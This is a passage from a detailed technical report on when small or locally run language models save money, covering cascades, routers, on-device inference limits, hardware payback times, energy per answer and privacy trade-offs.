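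The idea became popular with FrugalGPT, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that FrugalGPT cut costs by up to 98 percent, but that cascades save much less on complex tasks, where the small model often fails and the system has to pay for a full answer from the large one.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for cascades. It tested combinations of eight models on mathematics, general knowledge, factual questions and coding. With the same budget, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Adding a third model gained at most 0.43 points and usually gained nothing. The check that decided whether to escalate a question used only the small model's token probabilities or a simple predictor trained on past answers, so it needed no extra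 model call.

The token-probability checks in the selected cascades scored a right answer from the small model above a wrong one only 63 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Bouchard also found that a check helps less when it mainly detects that a question is hard, because the large model often gets those questions wrong too.

### Choosing a model before it answers

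A router picks the model before any model has answered, so the user waits for only one. A simple version compares each new query with old ones:

1. The developer runs every available model on a few thousand sample queries and records which answers were right.
2. When a new query arrives, the router finds the most similar samples.
3. It sends the query to the model with the best record on those samples, after allowing for price.

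RouteLLM, from 2024, instead trained a router on people's preferences between models' answers, and chose between one strong and one weak model.

A router saves much money only if it can predict which queries the small model will get wrong. Elbakoury and colleagues consider a small model that is right 90 percent of the time and a large one that is right 99 percent, with a target of 98 percent. If the router can't distinguish easy queries from hard ones, it has to send 89 percent of them to the large model to reach the target. Even if the large model costs 25 times as much as the small one, this saves only 11 percent compared with sending it every query.

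In practice, routers aren't very good at choosing the right model for each query. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the leading ones scored almost the same. Simply comparing a query with similar ones worked as well as much more elaborate methods. Even the best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would always find a model with the right answer if there was one. Training eight of the routers on ten times as much data, with larger and better-tuned components, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Most routers had learned which models are good in general, but not which would fail on a particular question. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers the beginning of a model's answer, which would make them more like cascades.

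Routing can still beat a single model. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 13 flagship models, of which GPT-5 was the most accurate. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or up to 31.7 percent cheaper at the same accuracy. That saving is useful but far below FrugalGPT's 98 percent. In the same test, it was hard to save money with FrugalGPT without losing accuracy.

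Several routers were less accurate than a single model. The commercial router from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, was 24.7 percent less accurate than GPT-5. The comparison isn't exact, because the router chose from its own list of models. Li and colleagues also tested routers on 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters. According to *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), the best small model averaged 68.0 percent by itself, the best router averaged 71.9 percent and a router called RouterDC averaged 61.3 percent. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) found that no router it tested was more accurate than the best single model on unfamiliar kinds of query.

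A router can save money without being more accurate than the best model, so some of these results are less damaging than they seem. But a developer who installs a router should compare it with the single best model for the job, which in 2026 may be a mid-sized model at low reasoning effort.

### Large models that plan and small ones that carry out

Many agents use a large model to plan and to hand subtasks to smaller models, called subagents, as model providers recommend. Each subagent gets only the text it needs and returns a short result, so the large model doesn't have to read every file.

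The saving depends on the moved subtasks' share of spending. If they account for a share s, and the small model does them at 1/r of the cost, total spending falls by a fraction s × (1 − 1/r). Moving subtasks that make up half the spending to a model eighty times cheaper cuts the total by just under half.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.2 percent on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems when it did both the planning and the work. When Opus planned and Qwen3.5-27B did the work, the score was 80.6 percent at about a fifth of the cost. The work that moved to Qwen must therefore have accounted for at least about 80 percent of the original cost. Qwen3.5-27B is far cheaper than Opus, but it isn't small by the usual definition.

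A small model can also write the plans for a large one to carry out. In the same study's software-repair test, a 4-billion-parameter model planned for GLM-5.1, a much larger open model, and the pair solved 72 percent of the tasks, close to the best result. On medical-records tasks, Opus scored between 86.7 and 93.3 percent when it carried out the plans, whichever model wrote them. The expensive model should do the hardest part of the work, which isn't always the planning.

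Moving most of a system's roles to a small model may save little money. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a phone-operating agent with several roles, all filled at first by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using an 8-billion-parameter model in every role except the central decision-maker made no significant difference to success, but the cost per task fell only from $1.26 to $1.12, evidently because the central role accounted for most of it. Using the small model in the central role instead cut the success rate to 10 percent, about 69 points below the system's usual setup.

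Dividing the work also adds cost, because both models need some of the same background. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared one agent working alone with a planner and an executor that both used the same model. The pair did slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly on harder tasks, and about the same with the stronger Opus 4.6. The single agent was consistently cheaper. The stronger model seems to have needed no separate planning step, which supports Novikov's point about large reasoning models. If that trend continues, the main reason to use subagents will be to save money, and developers will have to check that a cheaper executor saves more than dividing the work costs.

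## What can a phone or laptop run?

The home-automation researchers ran their local models on a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. A phone has about a tenth of that memory, no fan, and a battery that has to last all day. A good recent phone can run a model of about 3 billion parameters fast enough for conversation, and a well-equipped laptop can run one several times larger.

### What limits a local model

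The first limit is memory, because a model that doesn't fit can't run. A phone's processor, graphics chip and open apps share one pool of memory, so the phone needs far more memory than the model does. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), which describes building a model into an Android game, lists several open models and the memory a phone should have for each.

| Model | Parameters | File size | Phone memory needed |
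|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 614 MB | 2 GB |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 1,005 MB | 4 GB |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.6 billion | 2,583 MB | 8 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 4 billion | 3,650 MB | 12 GB |

In every row, the phone needs three to four times as much memory as the model's file takes up. In *Sustainability Is Not Linear*, Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues (2026) couldn't reliably run eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on mid-range and cheap phones. All eight ran at 4 bits on a flagship phone, the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, but the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models took well over 10 seconds to produce 100 tokens. They judged models up to about 3 billion parameters quick enough for conversation.

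Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text, because the chip has to read the model from memory for every token. On a phone whose memory delivers 60 gigabytes per second, a 3-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter can generate at most 40 tokens per second.

Phones slow down as they heat up. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, had an iPhone 16 Pro write the same 819-token essay 20 times in a row, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The phone peaked at 40 tokens per second, slowed sharply by the third essay and ended at about 24. A laptop with a fan and a modest Nvidia graphics chip held 132 tokens per second throughout. Someone who asks a question now and then won't notice the slowdown, but an agent that makes many calls in a row will run at the lower speed.

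The software is also immature. Tummalapalli and colleagues kept a Galaxy S24 Ultra cool by making it process the prompt in small pieces, but it took 91 seconds to read 258 tokens. The iPhone began answering the same prompt in half a second. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports that a phone became unstable under sustained use even when it was cool.

Running a model locally doesn't save battery. In *EnerInfer* (2026), a phone that polished text with its own model drew at least 38 percent more power than one that sent the text to a data center. A laptop used 12 percent of its battery to generate 20 answers of 1,789 tokens each.

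The last limit is storage. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple Intelligence now requires almost double the iPhone storage on latest models*, reported that Apple's AI features in iOS 27 need up to 14 gigabytes on newer iPhones, up from 8. An app that includes its own model needs additional space. Oliveira decided against testing four models partly because each would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to download, and someone who wants to try a word game would probably be less willing to wait. Apps that use a model built into the operating system avoid the extra storage and download, because they all share one copy.

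### A 300-token answer, worked through

Suppose a phone runs Llama 3.2 3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, at 4 bits per parameter. The model reads a 1,700-token message and writes a 300-token reply, about 225 words.

The parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes. The key-value cache holds two sets of numbers (keys and values) for each of the model's 28 layers. Each set has 8 groups of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

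2 × 28 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 115 kilobytes per token

That adds about 230 megabytes for 2,000 tokens. The total is a little over 1.7 gigabytes, about a fifth of an 8-gigabyte phone's memory, not counting the memory the software itself needs.

*HybridInfer* measured this model at 14 to 24 tokens per second on the Adreno 830, a graphics chip in 2025 flagship Android phones. At that speed, the reply would take 13 to 21 seconds. On a hot phone the speed fell to between 4 and 13 tokens per second, which is still usually faster than an adult reads, and the same reply would take 23 to 75 seconds.

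If a model running at 20 tokens per second wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens before answering, the user would wait 100 seconds for the answer to start. Providers' cheap models get much of their quality from high effort settings, which make them reason for longer, and a phone is usually too slow to do the same.

The reply's energy use can only be estimated from measurements on other phones. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured 0.146 joules per token on the S24 Ultra, with the screen off and a model half this size. If doubling the model's size doubles the energy, the reply uses about 88 joules, or 0.13 percent of that phone's battery. *AgentStop* (2026) cites a higher figure for an older phone, the iPhone 14 Pro, where Google's Gemma 2B used about 3 milliampere-hours per 100 tokens. Scaling that up to a model with 3 billion parameters gives about 150 joules for the reply, or a third of a percent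 of the battery. A hundred replies a day would use between an eighth and a third of a charge.

### What ships in late 2026

iOS 27, released in September 2026, brought a new generation of Apple models. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, of which it uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. The larger model needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory, which most iPhones lack, according to TechSpot's *iOS 27's most advanced on-device AI needs 12GB of RAM*.

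Core Advanced produces Siri's new voices and handles dictation. In Apple's own tests, graders preferred its dictation 44.7 percent of the time and the previous system's 17.6 percent. They preferred AFM 3 Core's written answers 45.6 percent of the time and its predecessor's 23.3 percent. Apple compared the models only with its own older products and did not report speeds.

Apple recommends its on-device model to app developers for tasks such as summarizing, classifying and refining text, extracting names and writing game dialog (Simon, 2026, *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*). It advises against using the model for basic math, code and logical reasoning. Apple sends its most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tool use by agents, to a model in a data center.

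Google's equivalent on Android is Gemini Nano, which the operating system manages and apps share. The versions for the Pixel 8 Pro had 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters, according to Chen and colleagues' survey of edge inference. Oliveira found that by May 2026 apps could send their own prompts to Nano on selected phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, OnePlus and several other makers. Developers can't swap in another model or control how Nano picks its words, and apps that rely on it need a fallback for unsupported phones.

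Google's Gemma 4 E2B generated about 30 tokens per second on Oliveira's Pixel 7 Pro, a 2022 phone, using only the main processor. Reading the whole 2.6-gigabyte file for each token would have required about 78 gigabytes per second, more than that phone's memory can deliver. Gemma doesn't need to because a large part of the file consists of lookup tables, and the model reads only a few rows of them per token.

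Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family covers a wider range of sizes. The table shows the scores from Kasnesis and colleagues' home-automation test and the highest speeds the bandwidth rule allows, which real devices don't reach.

| Model | Size at 4 bits | Phone, 60 GB/s | Laptop, 120 GB/s | Home-automation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.4 GB | 150 tokens/s | 300 tokens/s | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1 GB | 60 tokens/s | 120 tokens/s | 53.2% |
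| Qwen3.5 4B | 2 GB | 30 tokens/s | 60 tokens/s | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.5 GB | 13 tokens/s | 27 tokens/s | not tested |

In practice, the 9-billion-parameter model is a laptop model. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, which takes up 173 megabytes of storage and at most 228 megabytes of memory on an iPad Pro. Almost any phone has room for that, but the scores above suggest that a model of that size could be trusted to do little without training for a single task.

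### How the models fit

Ordinary quantization rounds a model's parameters after training, and Ehsani and colleagues cite earlier work in which quality dropped substantially when parameters were stored in fewer than 4 bits. In quantization-aware training, the model makes its prediction at each training step with rounded parameters, and training adjusts an unrounded copy of them to reduce the error. The finished model still works well when its parameters are rounded.

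Apple used this method to train its 2025 on-device model at 2 bits, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. A 2-bit parameter can take only four values, compared with sixteen at 4 bits, but 3 billion of them need 750 megabytes. Simon found that Core Advanced's experts sit in a 4.95-gigabyte file, or about 2 bits for each of the model's 20 billion parameters. Apple said the compression kept accuracy high, but its announcement had no scores for an uncompressed version, so the effect on quality is unknown.

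Sparse activation lets a phone hold a model bigger than its memory. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model picks new experts for every token, so all of them have to stay in memory. Apple keeps Core Advanced in flash storage, where the phone keeps its photos, and loads only the experts it needs:

1. A small part of the model reads the request and chooses a set of experts.
2. The phone copies those experts from flash into memory, beside a core of parameters that stays there permanently.
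3. The model writes with that set, and reselects about every 32 tokens.

The third step matters because flash is slow. At 3 gigabytes per second, copying 300 megabytes of experts would take a tenth of a second. Doing that for every token would limit the model to 10 tokens per second, but doing it every 32 tokens would add only about 3 milliseconds per token.

On a MacBook Pro, Simon found that Apple's Core Advanced and its safety models used 2 gigabytes of memory, while an open model of the same class used about 15. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced used a third as much energy as the most efficient open model but scored lowest of the four models. Simon's test can't show whether sparse activation, heavy rounding or the training caused the low score. *Paging the Experts* (2026) also ran a mixture-of-experts model from flash, on an iPhone, but didn't test whether it answered better than a smaller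 model that fits in memory, so the benefit of the extra parameters is unknown.

Multi-token prediction is a form of speculative decoding in which a small add-on to the model guesses upcoming tokens, so it raises speed without adding much memory. It suits phones because reading the parameters once can yield two or three tokens. Apple instead uses a separate draft model of about 9 megabytes. Neither method reduces output quality, though wrong guesses waste some energy.

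### A word game that asked less and less of its model

Oliveira's study describes putting a small language model into Palabrita, a word-guessing game like Wordle, in Portuguese, English and Spanish. Oliveira built the game alone over five days in April 2026 and wanted everything to run on the phone. The model was meant to invent a word, give it a category, a difficulty and a rarity, and write five hints, all in JSON, a strict text format that software can read.

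The first problem was malformed output. The model wrapped its JSON in code-formatting marks or translated the labels, so that "hints" became "dicas". Telling it not to add the marks cut that error from most answers to 20 or 30 percent of them. Oliveira then wrote a parser that tried several methods in turn. It stripped the marks, looked for anything resembling JSON, and finally ignored the labels and guessed each field from its contents. With Qwen3 0.6B, 15 to 20 percent of the successful parses needed that last method.

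Correctly formatted output could still have the wrong content. Asked for a five-letter word, the model might return "ventana", which has seven. In early tests, 30 to 50 percent of words had the wrong length. Firmer instructions and examples of rejected words lowered this to 10 or 15 percent, still too many for a game that depends on counting letters. Hints sometimes contained the answer. After three or so puzzles in one session, Qwen's hints became repetitive, so Oliveira had to restart the session regularly.

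Retries made the delays worse. Each puzzle took an average of two and a half attempts, and preparing seven blocked the screen for one to three minutes. Oliveira also points out that an output with more fields is more likely to contain an error. If each field is right 85 percent of the time, an output with seven fields is entirely right only 32 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for one with two fields.

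By the third day, Oliveira had stopped asking the model for the category, difficulty, rarity and two of the hints, and on the fifth day Oliveira stopped asking it to choose the word. In the finished game, words come from lists stored in the app, and the model writes three short hints for each word, which takes a second or two. If the model fails, the game still works, showing generic hints such as the number of letters.

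These error rates are one developer's estimates from a short project with two small models, and newer models may do better. Software that restricts a model to valid JSON would prevent the format errors but not the miscounted letters. The game may not need a model on the phone, because the final design takes its words from a fixed list and a large model could have written every hint in advance. Palabrita's Italian list has 446 words, which would need 1,338 hints. These would take up far less space than the smaller model, which is 614 megabytes.

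### How far behind the flagships?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model able to run on a single top gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each, plus its cache.

The home-automation test fits that range, at least for cheaper models. Gemma4 26B, available by April 2026, scored slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, a lower-tier model that Anthropic had released about six months earlier. The test used short tasks, and the lag is probably longer on the long jobs where small models fail most often. Developers may also tune small models to well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is.

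Phones run models more slowly than graphics cards because of physical limits. A top gaming card reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second from its own dedicated memory, and its fans let it draw several hundred watts. The S24 Ultra averaged about 1.5 watts in Tummalapalli and colleagues' test. Even the laptop's small graphics chip, running on battery, generated text 5.6 times as fast as a hot iPhone running the same model.

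A phone therefore can't do what a 30-billion-parameter model does now until a 3-billion-parameter model can do the same. The Gemma 4 models came out together, so comparing them shows the size of that gap. On the home-automation test, E2B got 57 percent of the cases right and the 26-billion-parameter model got 91 percent.

Better training has closed such gaps before. In Lu and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini roughly matched the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by September 2024 with less than half the parameters. They suspected, though, that Phi's score was partly due to overfitting. Better training helps less with factual knowledge, because storing facts takes parameters.

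## When is it worth running a model on your own hardware?

Running a local model costs almost nothing on a phone that someone bought for other reasons. Buying a machine to run a model rarely saves money, because the API bill it replaces has become so small.

### What a $5,000 machine saves

Suppose a $5,000 desktop computer writes 30 tokens per second without pause, or about 2.6 million tokens a day. GPT-6 Luna would write as many for $1.30, at its price of $0.50 per million. The machine would take more than ten years to pay for itself, and longer once its owner pays for electricity:

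days to repay = price of the machine ÷ (API price of a day's tokens − a day's electricity)

*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026), a comparison of local and hosted models on one research task, estimates that a Mac Studio draws 140 watts while answering. Answering around the clock, it would use 3.4 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs 40 cents at the American commercial rate of $0.12 per kilowatt-hour. The table shows the result for four models the machine might replace.

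| Model replaced | Output price per million tokens | API price of a day's tokens | Time to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B from a hosting company | $0.37 | $0.96 | 25 years |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $1.30 | 15 years |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $26 | 6.5 months |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $104 | 48 days |

A model that fits on this machine can't do the work of a flagship model, so the last row is less attractive than it looks. The Gemma row is the fairest comparison because the buyer could run the same model at home.

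Electricity prices also vary a lot. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) puts the European average for businesses at about $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, which would increase the 15 years in the Luna row to 35. At around $0.40, the paper's figure for Germany and Italy, the electricity would cost slightly more than Luna's tokens.

The table counts only the tokens the machine generates. If it also read ten tokens for each one it generated, Luna's bill would triple and the machine would pay for itself in about four years, even if reading took no time. But hardly anyone keeps a computer generating text all day. A hundred 300-token replies come to 30,000 output tokens, which would cost 1.5 cents with Luna.

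### One server, many users

A machine pays for itself sooner if it serves many people at once, because each read of the model's parameters serves a whole batch of requests. Knoop and Holtmann tested this on Nvidia gaming cards, including the $2,000 RTX 5090. They put the full cost at $0.02 to $0.09 per million tokens, with the card's price spread over two years, and found that the hardware paid for itself within four months at 30 million tokens a day.

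API prices have fallen since then. If two-thirds of the tokens are input, a million tokens cost 23 cents with Luna, so 30 million cost $7 a day. An RTX 5090 would now take more than nine months to pay for itself, before electricity and the rest of the computer. For a business that needs only a million tokens a day, that would take 23 years.

How quickly hardware pays for itself depends heavily on the price of the API it replaces. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an RTX 5090 running EXAONE 4.0, an open 32-billion-parameter model, would pay for itself in 2.3 months if it replaced GPT-5. With Luna's price, the same formula gives five years. Both figures assume that the card is busy through every working hour, and both exclude staff costs.

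Renting a data-center chip avoids the purchase, but you pay rent even when no one sends a request. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 at $6.98 an hour. Each request had 512 tokens of input and 256 of output. One percent of users waited at least as long as the time in the last column for an answer to begin.

| Requests per second | Cost per million output tokens | Wait for the slowest 1% |
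|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.60 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 | $0.79 | 0.08 seconds |
| 25 | $0.37 | 0.26 seconds |
| 50 | $0.32 | 1.0 second |
| 200 | $0.31 | 7.4 seconds |

Luna would charge $0.70 per million output tokens for these requests, including the charge for input. The rented chip therefore becomes cheaper only somewhere above 10 requests per second, or 860,000 a day, and it runs a much weaker model. This comparison also depends on another customer paying for the second H100 in the same machine. A company that had to rent both chips would still pay more than Luna's price at 25 requests per second.

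Renting more chips doesn't lower the cost per token; each chip has to generate more tokens. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) found that a rented A100, an older Nvidia chip, costs $2,241 a month and could generate about 288 million tokens in that time at 70 percent utilization. It would have to generate 3.7 billion to match the price of an API that charges $0.60 per million. A second A100 would double both the output and the rent, leaving the cost per token unchanged.

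### Reading contracts for 2 cents or for 15

*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much the number of requests can change the result for a single model. Lincoln and colleagues tested Olava Extract, a mixture-of-experts model that their company, Onit, trained to pull 26 items out of a contract, such as the parties, the end date and the liability clause. They call it small because it uses few of its parameters at a time, but they ran it on two H200 data-center chips.

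Olava was trained on about 90,000 labels that a large model had written and other models had checked. The test used 24 public contracts that were not in its training data, each labelled by at least two lawyers. Five large models were given the same contracts and instructions, without any worked examples. The table shows their precision, recall and F1, as in the relation-extraction study.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per contract | Average time per contract |
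|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract, 24 contracts at once | 0.812 | 0.874 | 0.842 | $0.018 | 314 s |
| Olava Extract, one at a time | same | same | same | $0.147 | 132 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.783 | 0.860 | 0.820 | $0.187 | 93 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.777 | 0.862 | 0.817 | $0.258 | 100 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.855 | 0.796 | $0.456 | 351 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.693 | 0.898 | 0.783 | $0.149 | 100 s |
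| GPT-5.4 | 0.686 | 0.902 | 0.779 | $0.262 | 194 s |

Olava had the best F1, but its lead of 0.022 on 24 contracts could be luck, and Lincoln and colleagues didn't calculate the uncertainty. Olava had also been trained on the exact answer format, which helped because the scoring allowed no rewording of names and didn't convert dates to a common form. Its clearest strength was precision, with the fewest unsupported answers. GPT-5.4 found more of what the lawyers had marked, so a lawyer who fears missing a clause might prefer it. All the models did badly on the annual value of a contract, where Olava scored 0.333 and the best model scored 0.476.

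Olava cost almost exactly as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro when processing contracts one at a time. In a batch of 24, it cost an eighth as much, although the average contract took more than twice as long.

Most law firms would pay more than even the batched figure. Both of Olava's costs match the rent of one H200 at $4.01 an hour, although the model ran on two. Counting both chips, a contract costs 3.6 cents in a batch and 29 cents when run one at a time, and the second figure is higher than the cost of four of the five large models. Those figures also leave out idle time. Two H200s rented around the clock cost $192 a day, so a firm would need to process about 1,300 contracts a day to match Gemini 2.5 Pro's cost per contract. At 200 a day, each contract would cost 96 cents.

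Lincoln and colleagues didn't test a lower-tier model such as Luna. At November 2026 prices, Luna would read a 50,000-token contract and write 5,000 tokens for three-quarters of a cent, less than half of Olava's lowest cost. A firm would have to check whether Luna's answers were good enough, but it could do that in an afternoon without renting a server.

### Old graphics cards

Hardware that a company already owns changes the calculation. Mohammad, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Economically Viable for Industry Deployment?*, built a set of tests called EDGE-EVAL for Nvidia's Tesla T4, a data-center card from 2018 that many companies still have. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for summarizing, answering questions from documents, and chat, and calculated how many requests it takes to recover the cost:

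requests to break even = (training cost + setup cost) ÷ (API price per request − local cost per request)

The smallest Llama broke even after 14 requests and the largest after 43. These numbers are too low to include much besides electricity. Even if each API request had cost one cent, avoiding 14 of them would save only 14 cents to put toward training and setup.

A day of a software developer's time costs about $570 at the average American wage. A request with 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs a hundredth of a cent with Luna, so a T4 would have to answer 5.7 million requests to pay for that day. EDGE-EVAL is good evidence that a small model runs well on an old card and that the smallest ones need the least energy, but not that companies save money this way.

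Mohammad and colleagues also found that loading a model into memory used 179 to 237 times as much energy as one request. They conclude that a company with little traffic should keep the model loaded between requests, but their figures suggest otherwise. Loading the smallest Llama takes roughly 460 joules, which a card idling at 10 watts would use in 46 seconds. If requests come minutes apart, unloading the model saves energy, though the next user has to wait for it to load.

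### Who pays when the model runs on a phone?

An app maker that runs a model on the user's phone pays nothing per query, because the user supplies the hardware, storage and battery. Oliveira estimated in April 2026 that writing hints for 100,000 daily players of the word game Palabrita would cost hundreds of dollars a day in API fees. At Luna's newer prices, it would cost $10 a day if each player needed 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens daily.

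A chat app has more to gain from running its model locally. A hundred replies a day, each with 1,700 tokens of input and 300 of output, cost 3.2 cents per user with Luna, or $3,200 a day for 100,000 users. The maker of a free app may not be able to recover that cost. With a local model, even a sudden influx of a million users would add nothing to the bill.

Running a model on your own hardware takes extra development time. Oliveira spent 30 to 40 percent of the AI-related work on Palabrita rewriting prompts and dropped five of the eight planned features. Each additional model would have needed its own prompts and tests.

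At the 88 to 150 joules per reply estimated earlier for a 3-billion-parameter model, a hundred replies cost the user less than a tenth of a cent in electricity. Storage and battery life probably matter more.

### Energy per answer

Most people who run a model on a desktop computer use more energy than a data center would for the same answer. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured this on eight kinds of chip with about a million real and test questions. They used two main scores:

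accuracy per watt = share of questions right ÷ average power

accuracy per joule = share of questions right ÷ average energy per question

Accuracy per watt can mislead because a chip that draws little power scores well even if it is slow. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored seven times higher per watt than on Apple's M4 Max, a chip for laptops and desktops. But the iPhone took 37 seconds per question and the M4 Max took 3.5, so the iPhone scored only twice as high per joule. Watts matter for heat, while joules determine the electricity bill and battery life.

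Data-center chips used energy more efficiently than the M4 Max when running the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, and their lead grew much larger when they served many users.

| Chip | Questions at once | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| Apple M4 Max | 1 | about 15,000 joules |
| Nvidia B200 | 1 | about 6,400 joules |
| Nvidia B200 | 64 | about 550 joules |

The M4 Max used more than twice as much energy as a B200 serving a single user, and 28 times as much as a B200 running a full batch. These measurements cover only the AI chip, but even if cooling and other equipment doubled the data center's energy use, the M4 Max would still use about 14 times as much as the fully batched B200.

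The pattern was similar for agent tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2, the M4 Max used 6.6 kilojoules per query to run MiniMax-M2.5, a large open-weight model, while a server with eight H100s used 2.3.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless argue that local models could take over much of the work of data centers. In their simulation, a router that chose correctly 80 percent of the time sent the easier questions to small models on an M4 Max. This used 64 percent less energy than sending everything to a 235-billion-parameter model in a data center. The researchers attribute the saving mainly to the smaller models rather than to the local hardware. A provider could presumably save even more energy by running the same small models in full batches.

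The paper also reports that local models could answer 88.7 percent of the single-turn questions, but that figure comes from picking the best of more than 20 models for each question after seeing the results. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, answered about 71 percent, and it needs far more memory than most people's computers have.

A company's own server can use more energy per query than a desktop computer because it draws a lot of power when idle. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* estimates that a server with two H100s draws 2,500 watts when idle, while a Mac Studio draws 25. If both are busy 30 percent of the time, the paper's power and speed figures imply about 16 watt-hours per query for the server and 8 for the Mac. A shared cloud service would need only 1.6. All three estimates are based on published power figures and assumptions rather than measurements, so they are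 accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

*A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) found that, on small hardware, the choice of device affected energy use more than the choice of model. Running a model on an ordinary processor used the most energy because it was so slow, while Nvidia's Orin, a compact computer for robots and similar machines, used the least.

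### Reasons that don't depend on price

If the model runs on the phone, nobody can intercept the request on its way to a provider, and no provider has a copy to leak, hand to a court or train on. A provider can promise some of this in its privacy policy, but the user has to trust the promise. Patients, clients or regulators may not accept that, so for a hospital or a law firm, privacy can be reason enough to run the model locally, whatever the cost.

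Running a model on your own hardware keeps only the model's processing private. The app can still send the user's text elsewhere, and an assistant that searches the web reveals its search queries. A "self-hosted" model may also run on rented servers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers students' questions about postponed exams, using a self-hosted 3-billion-parameter Llama chosen partly for privacy. The system runs on Railway, a commercial cloud host, so the students' questions leave the university even though they don't reach a model provider.

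A local model works without an internet connection, such as on a plane or in a basement, and during an outage at the provider. Palabrita needs no connection after the first download. But a small model knows few facts and can't look anything up without a network, so its best offline use is working on text the user already has, such as translating a menu or summarizing a saved report.

Running a model locally removes the network delay, a fraction of a second that matters for typing suggestions and short commands. On longer tasks, the device's slower chip adds many times more delay than that. In the home-automation tests, local models picked a label sooner than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the best local model took three times as long as Haiku to turn on a light.

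Someone who keeps a copy of an open-weight model can run the same version for years. Providers update and withdraw their models, and a prompt that worked well with one version may fail with the next. Keeping the same version helps a company that has to test or certify its software. The models built into iPhones and Android phones don't offer this, because Apple or Google decides when to replace them.

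A company that keeps using the same model file also keeps its faults and misses improvements like Haiku's, which became much harder to fool with hidden instructions within a year. The same parameters can also behave differently in another setup. Farinas and colleagues had three people score their assistant's answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness. The version they deployed, stored at 4 bits, averaged 1.24, while a full-precision version from a hosting company averaged 1.43. The two also ran on different software, so the lower precision may not explain the whole gap. An automatic judge, GPT-5.4, gave the two versions much closer scores, so a university that relied on it might not have noticed that the deployed version's answers were worse.

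### Apple's middle way

Apple's Private Cloud Compute tries to give a data-center model most of the privacy of a local one. Apple announced it in June 2024 for requests that are too hard for the phone. It works in four steps:

1. The phone decides that it needs a larger model and selects only the data relevant to the request.
2. It encrypts the request so that only certain Apple servers can read it. Those servers must first prove, with keys built into their chips, that they are running software that Apple has listed in a public log.
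3. A relay run by another company passes the request on, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.
4. The server answers and deletes the data. It has no permanent storage for requests, and Apple's staff have no remote login that would let them look inside.

Outside researchers can download Apple's server software and check that it does what Apple claims. This is stronger than a privacy policy because a phone wouldn't send data to altered software unless Apple had published it. Users still have to trust Apple's chips and hope that someone examines the software.

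Apple's Private Cloud Compute weakens the privacy case for small models, since the server can run a much larger model and batch requests from many users. It doesn't help people without a connection, and Apple can still replace the model at any time.

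## Do buyers choose the cheaper tier, and will the reasons for it last?

In 2026 companies sent a large share of their tokens to cheap models but spent most of their money on expensive ones. Whether this lasts depends on whether companies keep the savings when prices fall or buy a better model at the old price.

### Buyers upgraded while upgrading was free

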